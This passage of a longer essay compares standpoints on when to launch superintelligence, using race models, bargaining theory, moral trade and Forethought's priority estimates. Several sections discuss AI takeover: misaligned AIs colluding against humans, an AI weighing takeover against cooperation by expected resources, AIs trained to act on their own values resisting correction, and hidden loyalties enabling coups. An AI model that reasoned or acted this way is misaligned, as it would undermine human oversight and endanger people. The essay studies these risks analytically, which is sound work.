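The demand for consent is harder to answer. A defender of speed could say that the people who will die during a delay haven't consented to that either. But companies would be imposing a new danger on everyone, whereas nobody imposes old age on the people who die of it during a pause. That difference supports asking the public before a launch. It doesn't show that the public would be right to refuse, and a sick person who was outvoted would still have a serious complaint.

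Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, digital minds and other questions he considers harder, and it treats the launch date as something a single person could set. Haggstrom objects that this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish arguments for speed and, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one point of view. The objection has some force, because Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in the paper's conclusion without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. Still, the title limits the paper to "existing people", and Bostrom did the same kind of exercise from the opposite standpoint in 2003.

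Turning a good delay on paper into a law brings further problems. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It could come too early and use up public support for a later one.
- It could move the work to military projects or less careful countries.
- It could let faster chips and better algorithms pile up, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- It could harden into a permanent ban.

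A commenter replied that several of these describe a failed pause and so aren't arguments against a successful one. That is true, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause can't guarantee that it will succeed. If a ten-year pause had an even chance of lowering the risk by 20 percentage points and an even chance of raising it by 5, it would lower the risk by 7.5 points on average. That is slightly less than the 8.3 points that people now alive would need, but more than enough for the 25-year-old.

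## What happens when groups want different futures?

In Bostrom's timing models, one person chooses when to launch superintelligence. In practice, several companies are competing to build it first, and governments care which country the winner is from. A group that fears a rival will win may accept risks it would reject if it had no competitors.

### Racing for one's own side

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

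Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It keeps cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

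*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as rising from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

In the model, two teams can each prefer to win and still take every precaution, as long as their enmity is no higher than 0.5. With five teams, the limit falls to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams as well as building trust between them. Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies, so the percentages are only illustrations.

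A team's enmity depends on the standpoint it takes. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the leaders of each believe that a rival's superintelligence would leave the world prosperous but under foreign rule. Leaders who count everyone's welfare might value that outcome at 0.9, an enmity of 0.1, and would take every precaution. Leaders who care mainly about their own nation's power might value it at 0.3, an enmity of 0.7, and would cut safety until the chance of disaster reached 29 per cent.

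Even a team with no enmity may cut corners if its rival is reckless. Suppose μ is 1 and the only rival keeps its safety fixed at 0.5. If the first team is completely safe, it wins 12.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster is 43.8 per cent. The team minimises that chance by lowering its own safety to 0.83. It then wins 22 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 42.6 per cent. So a careful company can be right to take some risks to beat a careless one, but here doing so reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. Persuading the rival to take full precautions too would remove the danger.

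Knowing more about each other can make rivals less careful. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

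### Putting a nation first

The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". The title gives other countries a reason to assume that US officials would consider a rival's victory disastrous, though it doesn't show whether they do.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2025 for a more defensive kind of nationalism. He thinks a country has to look out for its own citizens. They rightly want their leaders to put them first, so a government that tried to serve all humans equally would end up in conflict with them. He also distinguishes a country's success from its citizens' success, because a fully automated country could become rich and powerful without benefiting anyone who lives there. Someone who cares about her compatriots may therefore have good reason to oppose an AI race that her country is likely to win.

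Ngo's main proposal is protectionism. When a small country opens its markets to a much larger one, it gets richer at first but may lose control of its affairs, and trade has often come before colonial rule. He expects the whole human economy to be in the small country's position once AIs run many companies. Governments could keep more control by limiting what those companies may do within their borders, even if this slowed growth.

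Several commenters thought that such countries would fall behind. One pointed to Qing China, which restricted foreign trade and later lost its dominance to much smaller industrial powers. Another said that slow growth is a serious problem if dictatorships and AI-run corporations keep growing quickly. Ngo answers that the United States and China together could deter everyone else from deploying power-seeking AIs, so his argument for putting one's own nation first depends on cooperation between rivals. He says the main obstacle would be trust between the two countries.

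Another commenter suggested that a government could try to benefit all humans while giving its own citizens extra weight. This would lower its enmity without requiring impartiality, and a moderate reduction may be enough in a race between two teams.

### Cooperation without a shared goal

Rivals can cooperate without caring about each other. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Byrnes points out that companies do this all the time. They write detailed contracts, put up collateral, hold money in escrow, inspect audited accounts and ask about a partner's track record. He grants that real goodwill has some advantages, since partners who rely on contracts need lawyers whenever anything changes.

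In the race model, two teams can double their expected payoffs by agreeing to a contract, even if both remain selfish. With enmity and μ both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. It wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so it can expect a quarter of the prize. If the teams agree in advance to give the winner two-thirds of the prize and the loser one-third, losing becomes half as good as winning, so enmity falls to 0.5. Both teams then take every precaution, and each can expect half the prize.

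But the winner has to keep its promise after it has a superintelligence and the loser doesn't. Byrnes notes that American companies can rely on contracts partly because they have courts and other institutions they trust. In countries without such institutions, business partners may meet each other's families and drink together before signing anything. No court can force a superpower to share its winnings, so rivals would need some protection that works before the race ends, such as joint control of the computers that run the AI.

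In *Morals by agreement* (1992, first published in 1986), the philosopher David Gauthier bases morality itself on this kind of mutual advantage. Economists usually define rational people as those who pursue their own interests as effectively as they can, which makes it hard to see why a rational person would accept moral limits. Gauthier answers that unlimited self-interest often leaves everyone worse off, as free riding does, so people would do better to agree on limits and keep to them. This approach is called contractarianism.

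Contractarianism connects reasons based on one's own preferences with reasons that a group can share. Each person starts from what she wants, as in a strategy, but the agreement gives everyone who joins it a reason to follow the same rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Gauthier thinks a moral theory is useless unless each person's reason endorses the duties it recommends. An AI company could accept a safety rule on these grounds without believing in a common good. It would need to expect to do better under the rule than without it, and to have a way to know that its rivals were complying.

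### Trading between moral views

People can also trade when they disagree about morality. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants less animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he would find it easy to stop eating meat. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty, but not enough to donate 1 per cent of her income for that reason alone. If Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria donating 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, both think the world has improved.

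Trade can even help people who want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights group and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control group. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

A donor who wants faster AI could make the same agreement with one who wants a pause. Suppose they choose pandemic vaccines as their shared cause, and each thinks their own lobbyists are twice as effective as the other's. Each believes that, without the agreement, the two campaigns together would do as much good as giving $500 to their own side with no opposition. They should both accept the agreement if they think a dollar for vaccines does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own lobbyists.

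Few organised markets for such trades exist. A website called Repledge, set up before the 2012 American election, planned to pair donations to one main party with donations to the other and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of legal uncertainty. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, but the commissioners split three to three.

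Ord thinks the greatest practical difficulty is trust, which he divides into two kinds. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which receipts or occasional checks can help show. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which he may not know himself. This second problem would be severe with AI companies. If a company promised to postpone a launch in return for government contracts, officials might never learn whether its engineers had already expected a delay.

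Trade may also reward bad behaviour. Ord mentions someone who starts eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop, and an AI company could similarly start a dangerous project in order to be paid to cancel it. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. That works only if buyers can recognise a project that exists mainly to attract payment.

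### Two ways to divide the future

A bargain has to settle how much each side gets. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies. The settlers want human societies like today's and gain 1 unit of welfare from each galaxy they receive. The builders want to create vast numbers of happy digital minds and gain 3 units from each. If they can't agree, they fight a war that destroys 80 galaxies and leaves each side with 10.

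One option is to maximise the sum of both groups' welfare. Another is the Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash. It first works out how much each side would gain compared with having no deal, and then chooses the outcome with the largest product of those gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two groups' welfare under the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their welfare without one.

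| Outcome | Settlers' galaxies | Builders' galaxies | Settlers' welfare | Builders' welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Largest sum | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Nash solution | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Maximising total welfare gives everything to the builders, because they get more welfare from every galaxy. The settlers would refuse, since even a war would leave them with more. The Nash solution gives each group half the galaxies and makes both much better off than a war would. An impartial utilitarian would regret that this produces 100 fewer units of welfare than the maximum, but she can't get the larger total unless someone forces the settlers to accept it.

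The Nash solution also has an advantage when groups disagree about how to measure welfare, because multiplying all of one group's welfare figures by the same number doesn't change the division. If the builders claimed that their digital minds were 1,000 times happier than the settlers had assumed, each group would still get 50 galaxies, so the builders couldn't gain a larger share by making that claim.

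A group can still improve its share by becoming more dangerous. Suppose the builders would win the war, keep 60 galaxies and leave the settlers with none. The Nash solution then gives the builders 80 galaxies and the settlers 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that bargaining theorists call the situation without an agreement the "no agreement position", and Gauthier's theory has a similar starting point. A contractarian may want to exclude advantages gained by force, but a group that already has them has no selfish reason to give them up. If each side expects to negotiate later, each has a reason to build up its strength now, which could start the race that the bargain is meant to prevent.

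Some prizes can't be divided. Ord suggests tossing a coin in such cases, and the two groups could do this if only one of them can set the goals of a superintelligence. The settlers could then expect 50 units of welfare and the builders 150, the same as if they had split the galaxies. But the loser would have to accept the result, and groups that dislike risk would prefer a division if they could find one.

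### How good a future could trade produce?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether trade could produce a future nearly as good as possible. They doubt that most people will come to agree on what such a future would be, even with superintelligent advisers. People who agree on simple improvements such as better health may disagree sharply once technology lets them choose among possibilities such as perfect bliss and great wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a more likely way to reach an excellent future is for some people to find the right values and then trade with everyone else.

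In the most hopeful example, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get almost everything they wanted, because the first group has little use for distant galaxies. Some groups could share the same resources. People who value happiness and people who value wisdom might together create a society whose members had plenty of both.

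Groups have much less to gain from each other when they want as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worshippers of different gods might have little to offer each other, even though they seem to agree on a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more groups to have unlimited wants in future, because wealth and superintelligent advice might lead people to want thousands of extra years of bliss or more galaxies than a rival. If so, the people with the right values might control too little to make the whole future excellent.

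Threats are a further danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover handed over her resources. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the world is worse by her standards than if he had never existed. If she gives in, he may spend the resources on things she considers worthless. Even rare threats could do enormous harm. Suppose 99 per cent of resources produce 1 unit of good per unit spent, and the other 1 per cent go into carrying out threats that do 100 units of harm per unit spent. The harm would slightly outweigh the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be worth giving up a lot to prevent such threats, but they aren't sure that groups with different values would accept a legal system that reliably did so.

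Trade also requires that several groups have power. If a dictator or a small committee controls everything, there may be no one to bargain for the right values. Majority rule can cause a similar loss if most voters ban something they barely care about but a minority values highly. Timing matters too, because people who bargain today might settle for wealth and comfort, which would take few resources to provide later. Once they have those things, satisfying any further wants may take far more.

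MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average be less than 1 per cent as good as it could be. Arguments about trade and moral agreement helped persuade him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. These are personal guesses, but even after taking trade into account, he still expects most of the possible value to be lost.

A person who reaches that conclusion might decide to seek power for herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is usually a poor plan. They imagine someone who has a billionth of the world's power and whose values nobody else comes to share. If the future would otherwise be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth under her complete control, multiplying her power by 100 raises its value only to a millionth. They think she can achieve more by reducing the risk of extinction or improving the future in a world where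 many people would eventually share her values. This is a good argument for an ordinary researcher but a weaker one for the head of a leading AI company, who may start with far more power and have a real chance of gaining most of the rest.

### Can anyone choose a fair procedure?

Whoever builds the first superintelligence might be able to choose how everyone else takes part in deciding the future. Nate Soares would prefer a competent international effort to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't expect one. He thinks a small group will probably have to take some drastic action to stop others from destroying the world with AI. In his view, the group should end the emergency and then leave the larger questions to a process that allows moral views to improve, without locking in its own opinions or those of any company, nation or generation. He asks readers to imagine how terrible it would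 be if the Romans had permanently fixed their morals 2,000 years ago.

Soares says that if developers do this properly, it shouldn't matter which of them gets there first. He guesses that even an AI acting only on what he would want after long reflection would choose to act on what humanity would want. Rivals who believed this about one another would feel little enmity and have little reason to race. But a foreign government can't inspect his intentions, and it would be reckless to trust its future to his guess about what he would want after reflecting.

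One critic replied that there is no neutral process for improving moral views. People choose a process because they like how it treats disagreement, so the choice already reflects their values. The critic borrowed Scott Alexander's comparison of moral principles to train lines that share a track for several stations and then separate. Different principles give much the same advice in ordinary life, so people don't have to choose between them. A superintelligence could take the world far beyond the point where the principles diverge, and their earlier agreement doesn't show which one to follow after that.

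The problem also affects simpler procedures. Suppose 100 people must decide how to use 100 galaxies, and 60 of them want one use while 40 want another. A majority vote gives the larger group all 100 galaxies. Equal shares for each person give it 60, and bargaining between the groups as equals gives it 50. All three procedures can seem fair, but whoever chooses among them decides what happens to as many as half the galaxies.

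A defender of Soares answered that he wanted to stop the people operating the AI from favouring their own views over other people's, not to remove human values from the process. The critic's objection doesn't defeat this more modest aim. If ten developers gave every living person an equal share of influence, they would keep only ten shares out of eight billion. They would still have decided to count people equally and to leave out animals and future generations, but they would have much less control than if they had chosen the future themselves.

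The example of Rome is less convincing than it looks. Another critic pointed out that people today judge Roman morals by modern standards, which makes later changes look like progress. A Roman might have seen some of them as decline. Likewise, if humanity spent 1,000 years in careful debate and concluded that eating babies was good, most people now alive would think the debate had gone wrong. Someone who hands the future to an open process has to decide whether any results would be unacceptable, and a rule against those results would impose some of her own preferences on the future.

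### Those with nothing to offer

Bargains favour people who can help or harm the other parties. A chicken can do neither, so a selfish farmer has no reason to negotiate with it. Future people can't reward anyone for leaving them a good world or punish anyone for preventing their birth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, but that animals can't. Companies could design digital minds that never complain, even if their lives are bad.

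People who care about digital minds can bargain for them. Suppose that treating digital minds decently would take 1 per cent of the majority's resources, and that a minority who cared about them controlled 3 per cent of all resources. The minority could compensate the majority in full and still have about two-thirds of its own resources left. This is an advantage of trade over majority rule. But the majority might then threaten to treat digital minds worse to get more from the minority, and beings that nobody cared about would still get nothing.

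Powerful AIs would be in a very different position, because humans might badly need their cooperation. In an exchange with Barnett, a commenter said that moral codes are agreements people make for their group's benefit, and complained that Barnett's views about AI didn't benefit the group he belonged to. Barnett, who is loyal to people now alive rather than to the species, replied that anyone choosing allies for practical advantage would have better reason to side with future AIs than with future humans, since the AIs would probably be far more powerful. Although he doesn't base his own morality on such calculations, his reply shows that contractarianism may be a poor defence of humanity's long-term future.

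The alliance could also be bad for people now alive. AIs that chose allies in the same way would keep humans as allies only while they were useful. Byrnes expects AIs without built-in kindness to cooperate when this serves their interests and to turn on people as soon as circumstances change. Such AIs could still cooperate very well with one another, perhaps by jointly designing a successor and giving it all their resources. So the methods that let selfish companies work together might also help AIs work together against humans.

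The commenter who argued with Barnett was more hopeful about peace. He thought advanced technology would let rivals prove how strong they were, so they could work out who would win a war and settle without fighting. But the weaker side might get very little from the settlement, and knowing more about a rival's strength could also make a race more dangerous, as it can in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

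Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that existing law would make conflict between humans and AIs more likely. They expect the two sides to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side always gets 1 more by attacking, but if both attack, each gets 2 less than if neither had.

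A law that reliably penalized the attacker by 2 would make peace the better choice for both sides. Barnett thinks giving AIs legal autonomy would benefit people now alive, and AIs with property and contracts of their own would have something to lose by breaking the law. The law would deter them only while someone could enforce it against them.

Reputation works in a similar way when the two sides expect to meet again. If an attack ended cooperation for good, and both sides got a payoff of 1 in every later round, peace would be worth keeping as long as each round had at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But Salib and Goldstein fear that each side will try to disempower the other permanently. An AI that succeeded would no longer need a good reputation among humans, since they would be unable to reward or punish it.

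## Which kinds of work gain or lose under each standpoint?

The table compares seven kinds of work from the five standpoints. A high rating means someone who takes that standpoint would gain a lot if society did more of that kind of work. It doesn't mean she should do it herself, since she might do better by free riding. An asterisk marks a rating inferred from the arguments below. The other ratings follow positions that writers in the debate have defended.

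| Kind of work | The strategist | Her community | People now alive | Humanity with its descendants | All sentient beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | High | High* | High | High | High, or neutral if successor AIs would do as well as humans |
| Preventing a small group from seizing power | High* | High* | High* | High* | High |
| Improving the long-run future beyond survival | Low* | Low* | Low* | High* | High |
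| Shaping AIs that humans may not control | Medium* | Medium* | Medium* | Medium* | High |
| AI welfare | Low* | Low* | Low* | Low* | High |
| Steering AI toward medicine | High* | High* | High* | Medium* | Medium* |
| Healthy living and brain preservation | High | Medium* | Medium* | Low* | Low* |

### Alignment research

Alignment research is valuable to anyone who could die in an AI takeover and to anyone who wants humanity to continue. Only an impartial planner has reason to hesitate, because the value of the research to her depends on whether humans would create more welfare than successor AIs.

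*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company's leaders will launch a system once the risk falls to 20 per cent, and that in two years a new law will forbid any launch with a risk above 1 per cent. If a new technique cuts today's risk from 30 to 18 per cent, the company launches before the law takes effect, with an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of at most 1 per cent.

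This danger matters most to people who count future generations, because they would want to wait longest. They have reason to work on launch rules as well as on alignment. The example doesn't show that alignment research usually backfires, since the research would make a launch safer if the company had planned to launch anyway.

### Preventing a small group from seizing power

In 1991, the leaders of a Soviet coup ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. An army of fully obedient machines would have carried out the order. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AIs to face decisions like this once armies and governments rely on them.

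Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take power. Developers could make AIs loyal to one leader instead of an institution, developers could hide such loyalties, or a few people could keep the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Governments could respond by buying military AI from several suppliers, and companies could train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Good security would also stop senior executives from secretly changing a system's loyalties.

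Nearly everyone gains from these measures, whichever standpoint they take, because nearly everyone would be outside the small group. The exceptions are the would-be rulers and people who expect to be their favourites. A patriot who wants her country to dominate the world could lose her own freedom if it did. Forethought warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once its rulers no longer need human workers or soldiers.

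One impartial argument supports the other side. Forethought uses a model in which the value of the future is the product of how well people handle several separate issues, so one bad mistake can ruin everything. If there are five issues and separate groups have a 60 per cent chance of getting each one right, all five go right only about 8 per cent of the time. A single ruler who has a 30 per cent chance of getting everything right, and otherwise gets everything wrong, is half as likely to get any given issue right but almost four times as likely to get all five right.

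The essay gives several reasons not to act on this. People who gather power may not use it as nobly as they intended, they may be wrong about who is responsible enough to have it, and they usually achieve more by pursuing things that others also want. The example also assumes that separate groups can't learn from or correct one another. Someone who cares about people now alive has little reason to consider the gamble, since those people would have a 70 per cent chance of living under a bad ruler.

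### Survival or a better future?

Most work on AI risk tries to prevent catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) compares that work with efforts to improve the future if humanity survives. Its model is a simple product:

value of the future = *S* × *F*.

*S* is the chance that no event this century locks in a future with almost no value. *F* is the expected value of the future if no such event occurs, as a share of the best feasible future's value. The best feasible future is one so good that there is only a one-in-10,000 chance of doing better.

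MacAskill illustrates the model with figures close to his own views. If *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, the future is worth 8 per cent of the best on average. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

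The general formula for this ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)]. It is above 1 whenever *F* is lower than *S*, so the argument depends only on the premise that humanity is more likely to survive than to use its future well. The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. It is 1.9 if *S* is 65 per cent and *F* is 50 per cent, and 9,801 if *S* is 99 per cent and *F* is 1 per cent. Forethought settles on roughly 100.

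These ratios compare solving each problem completely and leave out how hard that would be. Forethought guesses that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. Most people don't want to die, so they will demand protection as the danger becomes clearer, but few will demand that distant galaxies be put to the best use. Forethought also guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning that the same proportional increase in effort solves a smaller share of the problem. It treats the two factors as roughly cancelling out.

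With a ratio of 100 for scale, those guesses would put extra work on improving the future between 10 and 1,000 times ahead. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable, and says that if its case fails, tractability is probably the reason. That caution is sensible, because a company can do alignment research on its own, whereas rules about AI rights or outer space need many governments to agree. New fields also take years to build, so the case is weaker if AGI is less than about three years away.

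Forethought replies that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago and became tractable once people had founded organisations and worked out what to study. This is a fair precedent, but AI safety researchers can now test their methods on real systems, whereas nobody can test whether a rule for dividing galaxies leads to a good future.

Preventing a catastrophe may be less valuable than it first appears if catastrophes are more likely in badly run worlds. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and an *F* of 1 per cent. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that she lives in the badly run world. The future she saves is then worth on average 1.9 per cent of the best, about a fifth of the 10 per cent we would get by averaging the two worlds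 equally. But greater danger can also go with a more valuable future. Forethought notes that this would be so if computers can do much more with each calculation than we think, which would make AI takeover more likely and also potentially raise the future's value.

An impartial planner may also consider human extinction less bad than someone who wants humanity to have descendants would. Forethought thinks that if humans alone died out, other life on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. It puts roughly even odds on aliens settling this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. For the planner, the welfare of these other civilisations could replace some of what humanity would have created, but it would not console someone who wanted her own grandchildren to be there.

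### The same calculation for people now alive

MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily on Earth or beyond, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. He thinks this could still have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future, partly because a galaxy full of flourishing people might be billions of times more valuable than one solar system. Someone who only wants people now alive to have long, good lives would lose almost nothing by settling for the common-sense utopia.

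For her, *F* might be 90 per cent instead of 10. The table shows how that changes the argument if the chance of survival is still 80 per cent. The first row uses the series' figures, and the others are illustrations.

| Value of the future if humanity survives (*F*) | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from making the future ideal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
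| 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.44 |

At 90 per cent, the ratio has fallen by about 99 per cent from its original value, and survival is the larger problem. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. His argument depends on what the best future would contain, so it is strongest for people who care about vast future populations.

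However, survival doesn't guarantee a good life. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example, the average lifespan would be 13 per cent of what everyone could have had, and the ratio would rise again to 28. But the work required would be different, because people alive today would need fair access to medicine and limits on the power of whoever controlled it, and could ignore most questions about distant galaxies or the ideal population. People already care a lot about avoiding dictatorship, so this work is generally less neglected, even if few people study how AI could help stage a coup.

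### AIs that humans may not control

Developers who lose control of an AI may still influence what it does afterwards. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) calls work on this "backup plans", a category that includes attempts to give misaligned AIs somewhat better dispositions.

MacAskill and Davidson argue that such work could also prevent a takeover. For example, an AI with the wrong goals might still cooperate if it disliked risk. Suppose it could gain 40 units of resources for certain by cooperating, or attempt a takeover with an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing. If it cared only about the average gain, it would attempt the takeover, which averages 50. If it valued resources by their square root, the takeover would be worth 5 on average and cooperation about 6.3, so it would cooperate.

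An AI that took over but cared somewhat about people might avoid violence and leave them a flourishing society on Earth while it used the resources outside the solar system. Forethought suggests this as one way a takeover could go better than the disaster usually imagined. People now alive might find it almost as good as staying in charge. Someone who wanted humanity's descendants to settle the stars would lose most of what she hoped for. An impartial planner would need to know what the AI was doing with those resources to judge the outcome.

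Training an AI to spare humanity can conflict with keeping control of it, because an AI that acts on its own view of what is good may resist correction when its developers disagree. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, and training could raise the chance that the AI spares humanity from 10 to 20 per cent. Everyone's risk of being killed would fall from 9 to 8 per cent, saving about 80 million people on average. But if the same training raised the chance of a takeover to 11.25 per cent, the risk of being killed would return to 9 per cent. People would also be more likely to end up under AI rule, so even someone who cares only about people alive today should reject the training if she values human control.

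MacAskill and Davidson argue that developers can improve how AIs behave in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, at almost no cost, because the market puts little pressure on that behaviour. They are responding to an objection they take seriously, that competition will decide what AIs are like because companies will build whatever customers and armies want. Their argument seems right for small changes, but a military customer may still reject an AI that might refuse orders.

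In the comments on *AI character is a big deal*, one person defended work on AI character by arguing that alignment might not be too difficult. A critic replied that alignment was quite hard and that people would probably do better to buy more time. The two positions are compatible. Shaping an AI's values is most useful if developers can reliably give it some traits but can't guarantee its obedience, and of little use if none of the training lasts.

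### AI welfare

Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could copy themselves quickly and survive in places where humans can't. If digital beings can fare well or badly, laws made in the next few decades might affect the lives of nearly everyone who ever exists. This argument makes AI welfare one of the highest priorities for someone who cares about all sentient beings, but gives no reason to prioritize it to someone who cares only about humans.

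People who count only humans still have some practical reasons to treat AIs well. An AI with decent conditions has less to gain from rebelling, and having to pay AIs for their work would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs. But Forethought also warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could make loss of control more likely. If there were 1,000 digital beings for every human, and each human and digital being had one vote, humans would have less than 0.1 per cent of the votes.

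The disagreement therefore depends on which right is at issue. People now alive would lose very little from a ban on torturing AIs, but giving AIs equal votes would end human control within an election or two. MacAskill thinks that granting AIs either too few rights or too many could be a moral catastrophe, depending on which moral view is correct. Better evidence about AI consciousness would help people choose, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Forethought says that people might deny AIs welfare rights for selfish reasons even if granting them were the right thing to do.

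One way to manage this conflict is to pass laws that expire. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought recommends temporary rules for AI rights and cites Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founding agreements were interim, which helped persuade other countries to join. A temporary law would let people protect AIs now without binding later generations to a mistake. It would be less useful if AIs gained enough power under the law to block its repeal.

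### Steering AI toward medicine

Anyone who hopes superintelligence will save their life is predicting something about medicine as well as AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that biology's complexity, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back cancer cures more than a shortage of intelligence does. If Javorsky is right, better data and faster clinical trials could save people sooner, and launching a superintelligence early would save fewer people than supporters of an early launch hope.

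Medical AI is attractive to people who care mainly about themselves, their families or the living. It matters less for the far future, because patients cured today will not be alive in a million years either way. But Bostrom found that an effective treatment for ageing would make long delays much more acceptable to people now alive. Someone who wants a safer AI launch for the sake of later generations could therefore fund research on ageing to make waiting easier for everyone else. This works only if the money goes to medical tools, because funding that mainly speeds up general AI brings the danger closer.

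### Living long enough to see it

Someone who cares only about her own survival could also exercise or pay to have her brain preserved. The pseudonymous post *Immortality or death by AGI* compares such measures with AI safety work, using a model of the author's own future as an American born in 2001.

The simulation starts in 2023 and works as follows:

1. Until AGI arrives, people die at the rates in US life tables.
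2. The arrival date comes from a distribution fitted to forecasts on the website Metaculus, with a median of 2034.
3. Humanity then survives or dies out. The chance of surviving is higher if AGI arrives later, and levels off at 98 per cent.
4. If humanity survives, there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI eventually leads to a cure for ageing, after an average of five years.

| Outcome for the author | Probability |
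|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever cures ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the cure | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing cured | 43% |

The author chose the survival curve and the 80 per cent figure by judgement. One commenter called the five-year wait for a cure an "extremely wild claim", because experiments on ageing require people to age. In one version, the median arrival date for AGI is 2056, and the risk of extinction falls from 15 per cent to 1 per cent by 2060. Most people then have only a 1 to 4 per cent chance of dying from AGI, and dying before it arrives becomes one of the two most likely outcomes, so healthy living matters more and safety work less.

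An appendix to *Immortality or death by AGI* describes how each action would change these probabilities.

| Action | Which deaths it makes less likely | Which deaths it makes more likely | Author's estimate for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work | From AGI | None | At least a few in a million |
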